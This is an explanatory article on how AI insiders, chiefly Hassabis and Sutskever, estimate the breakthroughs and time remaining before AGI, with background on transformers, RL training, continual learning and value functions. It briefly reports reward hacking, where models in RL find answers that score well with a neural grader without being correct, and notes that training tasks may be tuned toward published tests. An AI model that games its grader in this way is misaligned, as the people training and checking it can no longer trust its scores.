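# How Many Breakthroughs Remain Before AGI: The Estimates of AI Insiders

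## What does it mean to count the breakthroughs left before AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work, though people who use the term differ on how capable it must be. Between 2024 and 2026, a number of insiders, meaning people who lead, work at or recently left an organisation that builds the most capable models, publicly estimated how much research remains before AGI. Several of them gave their estimates in terms of breakthroughs, which are new ideas that change how developers build or train AI systems, as opposed to steady improvements to existing methods.

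Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that one or two breakthroughs remain. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, argued in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had returned to an age of research (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, said in October 2025 that reliable AI agents would take about a decade of work. Others, including Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, have said that no large breakthrough is needed. Some of these views shifted during 2026, so the date of each statement matters.

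### How developers make a current model

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Most use a design called the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues at Google introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer represents each token, a word or piece of a word, as a list of numbers. In every layer it computes three more lists for each token, called a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the keys of the other tokens, converts the results into weightings that add up to one, and uses these to average the values. That average becomes the token's new representation. This allows a pronoun's representation to include information from the noun it refers to, however many words separate them.

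Earlier language networks were recurrent, meaning they had to finish processing each word in a text before starting the next. A transformer processes all the words in a training text at once. This suits graphics processors (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel, so developers could later train on much more text.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts every weight slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Nobody has to label the data or choose it with much care. Sutskever described the data to Patel as "the whole world as projected by people onto text". To predict it well, a model has to learn a good deal of grammar, fact and common reasoning.

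The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure adjusts it according to a score for the result. For conversation, the scores are based on human judgement. When OpenAI (2022) made ChatGPT, its trainers ranked alternative answers to the same message, and a second model learned to predict those rankings and supplied the scores. For mathematics and programming, a simple program can grade the results. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes this method.

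DeepSeek's model writes 16 answers to each question. A rule checks whether the final result is correct or, for code, a compiler runs it against test cases. The training procedure then subtracts the group's average from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer ends up at about +1.7 and each wrong one at about −0.6. Training makes the steps in the right answers more probable and the steps in the wrong ones less so. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from that question.

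DeepSeek gave the first version of its model no worked examples of reasoning at this stage. Even so, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school math students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its written reasoning grew longer, and it began to check its steps and abandon approaches that were failing. The method depends on a grader that the model cannot exploit. DeepSeek avoided using a second neural network to grade reasoning because, in large training runs, models tend to find answers that score well with such a grader without being correct.

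Once a developer releases a model, its weights normally stay fixed. The model can use instructions, documents or examples that a user puts into a conversation, but these don't change the weights, so a new conversation starts from the same place as the last.

This is the gap people mean when they talk about continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring lasting knowledge and skills while in use, after the main training has ended. Another frequent complaint concerns generalisation, or how well what a model learned in training carries over to new situations. *Improving Photo Search* (Rosenberg, 2013) describes a Google image network that generalised well. It was trained only on pictures from the web, where a flower tends to fill the frame against a clean background, but it also recognised flowers in people's untidy personal snapshots.

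Some insiders think that models lack a good world model, an internal model of how an environment behaves that a system can use to predict and plan. With one, a robot could predict that a cup pushed off a table will fall, without trying it. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Scaling means improving a model by using more computing power, data or parameters with a known method. The central dispute is over how many of these shortcomings scaling will fix and how many need a new idea.

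### Four breakthroughs that insiders have in mind

In October 2012 a team from Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto won ImageNet, an image-recognition competition, with a neural network now known as AlexNet. Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described the design in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The network had 60 million parameters and five convolutional layers, which check every position in an image for the same small patterns, and according to Sutskever it needed only two GPUs. Google built similar models and found they had twice the average precision of the other approaches it had tried. It bought the rights to the technology and released a tool that let users search their own photos without labeling them by hand.

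The transformer followed in June 2017, as a system for machine translation. Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger version for three and a half days on eight GPUs. On a standard English-to-German test, it beat the best earlier systems by more than 2 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale that measures overlap with human translations. The transformer reached a mass product in October 2019, when Google applied BERT, a pretrained transformer, to its search engine (Abril, 2019, *Google Says Its Latest Tech Tweak Provides Better Search Results. Here's How*). In an example from Google's *Understanding searches better than ever before*, someone asks whether a Brazilian traveller to the USA needs a visa. The old system missed the importance of the word "to" and returned pages for Americans going to Brazil. Google expected BERT to help with one in ten English-language searches in the United States.

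GPT-3 showed in May 2020 how far scaled-up pretraining could go. Until then, developers usually had to train a language model further on thousands of examples of a particular job before it could do that job. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained a model with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any comparable predecessor, and described the job in the prompt instead. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly with no examples in the prompt, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The last score was a record, even compared with models trained specifically for the test. GPT-3 did badly on some other tests, including several of reading comprehension.

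OpenAI (2020) opened a private beta of a commercial service within weeks, and nine months later OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) counted more than 300 applications. The general public did not encounter the technology until ChatGPT. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* covered its launch at the end of November 2022. By then OpenAI had moved on to a successor, GPT-3.5, and had added the training on human rankings.

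Reasoning models are the latest of the four. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) presented o1, a model trained with large-scale RL to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The model solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model. Accuracy improved with more RL and with more computing time per answer, which gave developers two new things to scale. OpenAI released an early version in ChatGPT the same day.

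| Breakthrough | Made public | Product | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | October 2012 | Google photo search, May 2013 | A little over six months |
| Transformer | June 2017 | BERT in Google Search, October 2019 | About two years and four months |
| Scaled pretraining (GPT-3) | May 2020 | OpenAI's developer service, June 2020; ChatGPT, November 2022 | Weeks; two and a half years |
| Reasoning through RL (o1) | September 2024 | ChatGPT, September 2024 | None |

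These delays are approximate, since Google Search may not have been the first major product to use the transformer. The zero in the last row also reflects a change in how laboratories publish. The Toronto group and the Google team published their ideas before anyone sold a product based on them, whereas OpenAI developed o1 in private and announced the idea and the product together. Sutskever told Patel that he had opinions about why people generalise better than models but could not discuss them freely. So an insider who says that one breakthrough is missing may already have a candidate in mind that outsiders cannot examine.

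The four cases are also less alike than counting them together implies. Convolutional networks dated from the 1990s, and Rosenberg attributed their success in 2012 to faster computers, more data and better training techniques. Vaswani and colleagues took attention from earlier translation systems, which had used it alongside recurrence, and found that they could drop the recurrence. Brown and colleagues called their own method a "relatively straightforward scaling up" of existing work. On a strict reading, then, GPT-3 was an instance of scaling and should not be on the list. Sutskever still includes it because he sees the breakthrough as the realisation that the recipe would keep producing gains.

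Counting only new network designs gives one breakthrough between 2012 and 2024, while counting every change in what most researchers worked on gives at least four. A forecast of "one or two more" is ambiguous in the same way. If the next advance resembles the earlier ones, its main ingredient may already be in print, but nobody has yet shown that it works at scale. Even after someone does, the field may be slow to notice. As Patel pointed out to Sutskever, the transformer did not become famous at once, and researchers adopted it as they saw it work with more and more computing power.

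### What AI can do in December 2026

Many of the best-known estimates date from 2024 and 2025, when models were much weaker than they are now. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859. He had worked on it for about six weeks with Anthropic's model Claude, and the proof checker Lean confirmed the result. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each released a computer-checked proof of a 1979 conjecture in complexity theory. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest models designed three working electronic devices from scratch and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Ordinary office work has been harder to hand over to models. Hong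 (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asked whether Fable 5.2 is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, a definition of AGI that leaves out physical work and most whole jobs. He answered "almost," because the model still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks. Simple errors are no longer the reason, and he found the remaining gaps harder to describe.

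## What does Demis Hassabis think is missing?

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures. He was chief executive of Google DeepMind when he made most of the statements below. He gave up that post on 5 August 2026 to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, including the ability to come up with a new theory of physics.

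### What he said, and when

In January 2025 Hassabis named missing abilities but did not count them. When the journalist Kantrowitz asked him what it would take to reach AGI, he listed "reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory" (*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, Kantrowitz, 2025). He added that models were strong at some tasks but surprisingly weak at others, and that they could not invent their own scientific hypotheses. He thought AGI was "probably three to five years away".

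At an Axios summit in San Francisco on 4 December 2025, Hassabis guessed that "one or two more big breakthroughs" would be needed in addition to scaling, according to Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025). He meant advances at "Transformer level or AlphaGo level", not the innovation that goes on all the time, some of it in scaling itself. He put AGI at "5 to 10 years away", further off than he had said in January.

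AlphaGo is the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. Go has far too many positions for a computer to search them all, so DeepMind trained a neural network to recognise promising moves and had the program search among those. Neural networks, reinforcement learning and the search method, Monte Carlo tree search, all existed already. AlphaGo was therefore a new combination of known methods for a single game, whereas Hassabis's other yardstick, the transformer, was a new network design that turned out to suit many kinds of data.

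In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Hassabis widened the range, telling Bloomberg that he could imagine one or two breakthroughs, "maybe a small handful, less than five", according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), an unofficial summary with quotations. According to the same summary, he put the odds at 50% that transformers alone would be enough and 50% that AGI would arrive by 2030. In an interview with Kantrowitz at the same forum, *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, he went back to "one or two". He said it remained to be seen whether scaling existing ideas would be enough, but "if you were to push me" he would bet on needing something new. He also told Kantrowitz that AGI was five to ten years away, which is hard to reconcile with a 50% chance of it by 2030.

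By April, Hassabis thought that existing techniques might reach AGI with incremental innovation, or that one or two big ideas might still be missing. "My betting is about 50-50," he said in StationLM's *How to Build the Future* (2026), a machine transcript of his interview at the startup investor Y Combinator, and he doubted that more than two were left. The famous count of "one or two" therefore applies only if something is missing, and he thought it about equally likely that no breakthrough remained.

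He gave the same odds that month in a video interview, *Demis Hassabis: Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution*, and saw "a very good chance" of AGI within five years. In May he told a Stanford audience that AGI would come in about 2030, plus or minus a year (McDowell, 2026). In July he wrote in an essay on X that AGI was "probably only a few short years away", as quoted in TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*. In October he told the *Wall Street Journal*'s magazine that AGI was two to three years off. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

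| Date | Breakthroughs still needed | When he expected AGI | In calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | A list of abilities, no count | Three to five years | 2028–2030 |
| December 2025 | One or two | Five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| January 2026 | One or two, perhaps up to four | Five to ten years; 50% by 2030 | 2031–2036; 2030 |
| April 2026 | Even odds: none, or one or two | About 2030 | About 2030 |
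| May 2026 | No count quoted | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | No count quoted | Two to three years | 2028–2029 |

Hassabis's October 2026 range falls inside the one he gave in January 2025. Between those dates his estimate lengthened, peaking in December 2025, and then shortened again. Newspapers, however, took the October figure as the latest step in a steady move toward earlier dates. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026), for example, follows his estimates from the December peak and concludes that the pace has clearly picked up.

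### Continual learning

Hassabis did not include continual learning in his January 2025 answer, but it was on both lists he gave at Davos and both he gave in April. He mostly has agents in mind. An agent can already do parts of a job, but it does not adapt to the place where it works. If a company uses one in its accounts department, someone has to explain the department's practices in every session or write them down for it to read. An agent that learned continually would pick them up by doing the work. He told Y Combinator that the lack of this ability is one reason agents can't do full tasks, and that people could otherwise "fire and forget".

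Training a neural network on something new can damage skills it already has, because it keeps them all in the same weights. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it is a risk of the obvious method, which is to go on training the model while people use it.

A network with only two weights can show this. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs. The network first learns that the input (1, 1) should give 2, and ends up with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1. It then trains on a second example, in which the input (1, 0) should give 3. Because x₂ is zero here, only w₁ affects the answer, so training raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ unchanged. The network now gets the second example right, but for the first input it gives 4 instead of 2. Training on both examples together would have found weights that fit both, w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1.

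One possible remedy is to mix old examples in with the new ones. DeepMind did something similar in 2013 with DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. DQN stored stretches of its past play and trained on them repeatedly. Hassabis says the team borrowed this from neuroscience. His doctorate was on the hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps form memories, and he describes how the brain replays important episodes during sleep and works them into existing knowledge. In the April video interview, he suggested that AI may need a similar process of consolidation.

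Nobody has worked out how to do this well for a system that took months to train. The old examples for a large language model include much of the text on the internet, and it is hard to tell which ones are needed to preserve which skill. Games also have a score, which shows whether what a program has just learned made it play better. An assistant seldom gets such a clear signal from its users, and some of what they tell it is wrong. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, could learn on top of the knowledge it already had. But he called games "a lot easier than the messy real world" and did not know whether the same techniques would carry over.

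For now, developers give the model more to read instead of changing its weights. They can lengthen the context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. They can also use retrieval, in which software searches a store of documents or past conversations and puts the relevant passages into the window. Agents can also write notes for themselves and read them at the start of the next session. Garry Tan, who interviewed Hassabis for Y Combinator, compared these workarounds to duct tape. Hassabis agreed and said the brain's method is far more graceful than putting everything into the context window.

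These substitutes work well for facts. They can also pass on simple skills, since GPT-3 could already learn a simple task from a few examples in its prompt. What someone gains from a year of practice is much harder to write down, and whatever the notes leave out is lost when the session ends.

In January 2026 Google released a feature in this area called Personal Intelligence, which draws on a user's own data. Hassabis described it to Kantrowitz as "the first baby steps" towards a personalised assistant. He wanted to go beyond putting the data in the context window to a technique that "actually changes the model over time", which he said "has not been cracked yet". In April he told Y Combinator that the problem was still unsolved. In October, 24matins listed continual learning first among the obstacles to AGI, but it relied on his April remarks. None of the reports on his new date mentions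 a solution. He says that all the leading laboratories are working on the problem, and one of them could have a solution it has not made public, as OpenAI did with o1.

### Long-term memory

Hassabis lists memory separately from continual learning, though the two overlap. Continual learning would change what a system can do, while a better memory would let it recall the relevant part of its past when needed. He compares the context window to a person's working memory, which holds about seven digits. A model's context window can hold a million tokens or more, but he complains that developers fill it with everything, including things that are unimportant or wrong.

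Hassabis would like an assistant to understand what has been going on in a person's life over a month or two, but video quickly fills even a large context window. He estimates that a million tokens cover only about 20 minutes of live video. At that rate, watching someone's 16-hour waking day would take 48 million tokens, and a month would take more than 1.4 billion.

A much larger context window would help, and it is one way existing methods might be enough, but Hassabis doubts that size alone will be sufficient. Even a machine that stored everything perfectly would have to search for what matters to the decision at hand, which takes computation. He would rather have a system store only "the important things", as he thinks the brain does. It could then remember in June that its user turned down a job in April, and why, without rereading everything from the spring.

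### Planning and world models

Hassabis illustrates long-term planning with a student who spends four years on a degree to get a better job in ten years. Such a plan is hierarchical, with the large goal broken into smaller ones, such as passing a course, and those into tasks such as this evening's reading. If the student fails the course, the plan for the year changes but the career may not. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that current systems can make short plans on a single timescale but not these longer ones. A system that could make them might run a research project for several years, whereas today's agents carry out steps that someone else has chosen.

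Hassabis considers planning with a world model essential for AGI, and in April he named world models as a possible missing breakthrough. To plan, a system has to predict what its actions will lead to. AlphaGo could do this easily because the rules of Go determine exactly what each move does to the board. A kitchen has no such rules, so a robot there would need to learn a world model to make these predictions. It could then predict how several courses of action would turn out from the current scene, carry out the best one, and repeat the process as the scene changed.

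Google DeepMind already has partial versions of a world model. Its video generator Veo can produce 10 or 20 seconds of a realistic scene, and Hassabis takes this as a sign that it has learned some intuitive physics, such as how liquids behave, though he concedes that the physics isn't completely accurate. A video can also look right without correctly predicting what will happen if a robot pushes a particular glass, and planning depends on that prediction. Genie, which he calls an interactive world model, comes closer, because a user can act inside the scene and see it respond. In April he said that he would have been "pretty amazed" to see such systems five or ten years earlier. The company plans to combine video, images and the rest in one model.

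Robots are further behind. Hassabis told Bloomberg in January 2026 that a breakthrough in physical intelligence was 18 months to two years away, or between mid-2027 and the start of 2028. Stellar Moments lists three obstacles he named: algorithms that need too much data, robot hands that fall far short of human ones, and a shortage of training data, which is harder to generate for physical tasks than for digital ones.

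### Consistency and invention

Hassabis calls current AI a "jagged intelligence". In April he said that a model could solve problems at the gold-medal level of the International Mathematical Olympiad and still make elementary errors if someone worded a question in a certain way. He likes to play chess against Gemini and read its reasoning as it plays. Sometimes it identifies a move as a blunder, fails to find a better one and plays it anyway.

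This unevenness limits what people can delegate. If an agent does 95% of a task well, someone still has to check all of it to find the other 5%. People could hand the whole task to a consistent system. Yet Hassabis does not seem to think that fixing the unevenness requires a breakthrough. He told Y Combinator that "one or two tweaks" might be enough to close the gaps in reasoning.

Progress since April partly supports him, because Mollick no longer attributes the remaining gaps between Fable 5.2 and human experts to simple errors. Hassabis had already changed his wording by then. In January 2025 his list began with reasoning in general, but a year later at Davos he asked for better "long-term reasoning and planning".

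He has conceded least on invention. In January 2025 he asked whether a system could have invented Go, or come up with relativity from what Einstein knew at the time, and he has since turned the second question into a proposed test for AGI. At Davos he was unimpressed by AI solutions to problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, because he considers proving a conjecture easier than thinking of a good one. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a far greater achievement, but it answers a question that a human asked, so by his standard it does not settle whether AI can invent.

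### Why his date moved closer

Hassabis could have brought his date forward because someone had made one of the missing breakthroughs, because he now thought fewer were necessary, or because research had sped up. He did not say in any of these interviews that a breakthrough had arrived, and the number he thought necessary did not clearly fall. He gave Bloomberg even odds in January 2026, the same week he told Kantrowitz that AGI was five to ten years away. He gave even odds again in April, when his date was about 2030.

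His fullest explanation comes from May and is mostly about agents. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that his forecast reflected growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path. "We can see agents really happening now," he said. He told the Stanford audience that agents and tool use had become useful that year, and that several things he had expected later had already arrived. Such evidence that the existing approach was working would be a good reason to raise the odds that no breakthrough is missing, but he gave no new odds.

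Faster research may also have contributed to the earlier date. He told Axios that coding agents were making engineers "much more productive", which he called "soft self-improvement". In April he had said that coding and mathematics tools help the leading laboratories build their next models. He did not give this as the reason for an earlier date in either interview. He also admitted to Axios that some of his language in May, such as "foothills of the singularity", was deliberately "a little bit provocative" because he wanted governments and economists to prepare. That comment did not refer to the forecast itself.

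The change in October is harder to explain. His range moved from 2029 to 2031 in May to 2028 to 2029 in October, which made its midpoint about a year and a half earlier. Kanchwala quotes no reason from him. 24matins credits the progress of agents. The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻, in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), points instead to Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also runs, which raised $2.1 billion in May and plans its first human trials. Neither outlet supports its explanation with a quotation, and a drug company's funding is weak evidence about whether models can learn continually.

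In April he had said that his timeline had "not really" changed since 2010, when his co-founder Shane Legg used trends in computing power and algorithms to predict that AGI would take about 20 years, or until about 2030. Every range Hassabis gave between January 2025 and May 2026 included 2030 or began just after it. The October range is the first to end before 2030.

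## Why does Ilya Sutskever say that scaling is no longer enough?

By April 2026 Hassabis thought it about as likely as not that no breakthrough was missing. Ilya Sutskever is sure that one is missing, and that current methods will stop improving before they produce a system that learns as well as a person. He worked on AlexNet and GPT-3, was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024, and led the research behind its reasoning models, according to NVIDIA (2026), an investor in his current company. He founded the company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. Its only planned product is a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.

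### Research, then scaling, then research again

In the interview that Patel published on 25 November 2025, Sutskever said that AI researchers tinkered with many ideas from 2012 to 2020 to see what worked. GPT-3 then convinced the field that pretraining would keep improving with more data and computing power, and from about 2020 to 2025 developers concentrated on scaling it up. Now, he said, AI is back in an age of research, "just with big computers".

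Scaling appealed to companies because it was a safe investment. Researchers had found scaling laws, formulas that predict how far a model's errors will fall as developers add parameters, text and computing power. A company could estimate what it would get for its money, whereas nobody can promise that a team of researchers will have a good idea. Sutskever said that everyone therefore pursued scaling, and the industry ended up with more companies than ideas.

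Sutskever says scaling is no longer enough because the text used for training runs out. He had made this point in December 2024 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, while accepting an award for a 2014 paper. Pretraining "as we know it will unquestionably end", he said, as Dastin (2024) reported for Reuters. He called data the fossil fuel of AI and explained that computing power keeps growing while "we have but one internet", a remark quoted in Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*.

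Pretraining requires computation roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. A developer with 100 times more computing power who increases both equally will need 10 times more text. The gains also shrink as computing power grows. Under a typical scaling law, each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the reducible part of a model's prediction error by the same percentage. If that were 10%, a hundredfold increase would cut it by only 19%. Sutskever told Patel that models at 100 times the scale would certainly be different, but he did not believe that "everything would be transformed".

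In the 2024 talk, Sutskever expected agents and synthetic data (training data that models generate) to come next. By the time of the interview, developers were also scaling RL, and he had read on Twitter that they now used more computing power for it than for pretraining. He considers this a poor use of computing power because a model must write very long attempts and learns relatively little from each one.

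There is also less room to increase RL now. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that scaling RL much further will be prohibitively expensive if it already takes as much computing power as pretraining. Ten times as much RL adds only 9% to a training budget when RL makes up 1% of it, but multiplies the budget by five and a half when RL makes up half. Developers can still look for ways to help models learn more from each attempt, but Sutskever would hesitate to call that scaling and considers it closer to what researchers did before 2020.

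### High scores and poor work

Running out of text matters because, in Sutskever's view, models don't learn well from what they have. He is puzzled that models in 2025 did very well on difficult tests but had far less economic impact than their scores implied. He gives the example of a user who asks a model to fix a bug in a program. The model apologises, fixes the bug and introduces another. When the user points this out, it apologises again and brings back the original bug, and it can go on alternating between the two.

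Sutskever gave two possible explanations for why models' test scores rise faster than their usefulness. The first, which he called whimsical, is that reinforcement learning (RL) makes models too single-minded. The second is that developers train models on the wrong tasks. In pretraining they did not have to choose, because they used all the data they could get. For RL, someone has to design each kind of task, and Sutskever has heard that every company has teams doing this. Those teams want the next model to look good on release, so they take ideas from the published tests, perhaps without meaning to.

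This is a problem only if skills don't carry over from one task to another. Patel asked why a model that beats everyone at programming competitions would not also develop good judgement as a programmer. In reply, Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every problem and memorises all the techniques. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second student would have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, but even more so, because developers collect every competition problem and then generate variations on them.

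He doubts that pretraining gives a model whatever the quicker student had to begin with. By age 15, a person has taken in a tiny fraction of the data in a pretraining run and knows much less than a model. But Sutskever says that 15-year-olds understand what they do know more deeply and would not make the mistakes that models make.

### Why people need fewer examples

Sutskever thinks the most fundamental problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". They need far more examples than people do, and they are harder to teach. A senior researcher can train a junior one by talking through problems and showing them code, without preparing a graded exercise for every lesson.

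People may only seem to learn quickly because evolution has given them a head start. Sutskever cites LeCun's observation that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. But the teenager's ancestors had been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years. Sutskever accepts this explanation for vision and movement. He remembers that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, although he had spent most of his life in his parents' house and had seen little variety.

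People also learn mathematics and programming from few examples, though both are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. Sutskever infers that people have a better general method of learning, as well as useful built-in knowledge. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since people may learn mathematics partly by reusing older abilities, such as their sense of space and quantity. He also says that if a biological neuron does more computation than researchers think, matching human learning could take much more computing power. Still, people show that such learning is possible, and he believes some principle of machine learning could reproduce it.

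### What a value function would fix

Much of the interview is about value functions. In RL, a value function estimates how well a task is going before it is over. A chess player who loses a piece for nothing knows the last move was bad without finishing the game. As Sutskever describes it, the RL method behind early reasoning models has no such estimate and gives every step the same score, based on the final result.

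Suppose a model is trying to prove a theorem, and a value function puts its chance of success at 40%. A useful first step raises the estimate to 50%. The model then takes a wrong turn, which lowers the estimate to 10%, and thousands of steps later the proof fails. The estimate has changed by +10, −40 and −10 percentage points. These changes add up to the overall drop from 40% to zero, but the wrong turn gets most of the blame. Without a value function, training would also discourage the useful first step, because the attempt failed.

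Patel raised a difficulty that DeepSeek had described. There are so many possible lines of reasoning that it may be hard to learn the value of each unfinished one, especially since a model often pursues a wrong idea and then backtracks. Sutskever replied that this showed a lack of faith in deep learning, and he expected developers to use value functions in future if they weren't already.

Even so, he thinks a value function only makes RL faster. Given enough attempts, ordinary RL will also find the useful steps, because they turn up more often in successes than in failures. Finding them sooner does not make the resulting skill transfer to other kinds of work. A value function for a complex task is also usually a neural network, so it may misjudge unfamiliar situations just as the model it guides does.

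Sutskever finds the human equivalent far more robust. Learner drivers can tell immediately how badly they are driving, without anyone scoring them. He suspects that emotions play a part, and recalls reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man remained articulate and could solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. The *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* commentary points out that the damage may have affected his reasoning as well as his emotions. Sutskever offered the case only as a hint about what might be missing.

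### Five to twenty years

When Patel asked how long it would take to build a system that could learn as well as a person and then become superhuman, Sutskever said "5 to 20" years, or between late 2030 and late 2045. He imagines releasing something like a brilliant, eager 15-year-old that would then learn to be a programmer or a doctor on the job. This differs from AGI in the sense of a machine that can already do every job. By that standard, he says, a human being is not an AGI either, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and learn what they need. Sutskever therefore makes continual learning part of his definition of the goal, whereas Hassabis treats it as one item on a list.

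Sutskever expects current methods to "go some distance and then peter out". He thinks the companies using them could still earn enormous revenue, but perhaps not profits, because their models would all be similar. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports in an update that he qualified this on X within three days. He wrote that scaling would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing. The two statements are consistent if "peter out" means that the improvements will never produce a system that learns like a person. But then ordinary progress, however large, can't count against the forecast, and he gave no date by which the current approach should run out.

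Sutskever has made few public statements in 2026. In July, when Nvidia invested in SSI and agreed to help expand its computing power tenfold, he said in a statement published by Nvidia that "we have research that is worthy of scaling up". He had told Patel that SSI already had enough computing power to find out whether its ideas were right, noting that no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs. The new deal suggests he now thinks at least one of those ideas is right. He therefore seems to object only to scaling the present recipe.

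Sutskever has said only that the research concerns "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions", as quoted in The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. Nvidia saw some of the work before it invested, which is modest evidence that the research has substance. But Nvidia also had another reason to invest, since it won a customer that had relied mainly on Google's chips.

Nobody else can examine the idea. SSI had released no notable models or papers by late July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* raised hopes of a launch, but no launch followed. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) later put the chance of any release or announcement before 2027 at 8%. One guess, in the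 Effective Altruism Forum commentary, is that SSI has no great idea that its rivals lack, and that secrecy conveniently hides this.

### LeCun, Sutton and Chollet

Other prominent researchers also want a different method, and they describe theirs in public. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company, AMI Labs. He thinks the main mistake is to learn from text. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in roughly 2 megabytes a second through the eyes, for a total of about 10¹⁴ bytes, as much as the text in a large pretraining run. On this view, children learn from at least as much data as models do, and their data is richer because it shows them how objects behave. Sutskever's memory of seeing little variety as a five-year-old is evidence against this view, since many of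 those bytes must have shown the same few rooms.

LeCun wants to replace next-token prediction with a world model trained largely on video. His design, JEPA, hides part of a video and predicts a summary of the missing part, as a list of numbers, instead of predicting every pixel. The summary can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. A robot can then use these predictions to plan. In June 2025 his group at Meta released V-JEPA 2, which trained on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could direct a robot arm to pick up and move objects in laboratories not included in its training data. In January 2025 LeCun predicted that a new type of AI system would displace the current one within three to five years. A few months earlier he had said human-level AI could take a decade.

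Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for developing reinforcement learning, objects to imitation itself. On a podcast in September 2025, he argued that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, when it should learn to predict what will happen if it acts. He said the model has no goal in the world, so nothing that happens after it responds can show that the response was wrong. He would build an agent with a value function and a world model that learns from the results of its own actions throughout its life, with no separate training stage. Sutton considers value functions central to intelligence, while Sutskever treats them as a way to speed up reinforcement learning. Sutton's best-known forecast dates from 2015, when he gave human-level AI a one in four chance of arriving by 2030 and an even chance by 2040.

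François Chollet, co-founder of the AI company Ndea, holds the view closest to Sutskever's. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, so a model shows little intelligence by doing well at a task it has practised a million times. He wants systems that respond to a new problem by writing a short program to explain it, using a neural network to guide the search for that program. In 2025 he shortened his estimate of the time until AGI from about ten years to about five, or around 2030.

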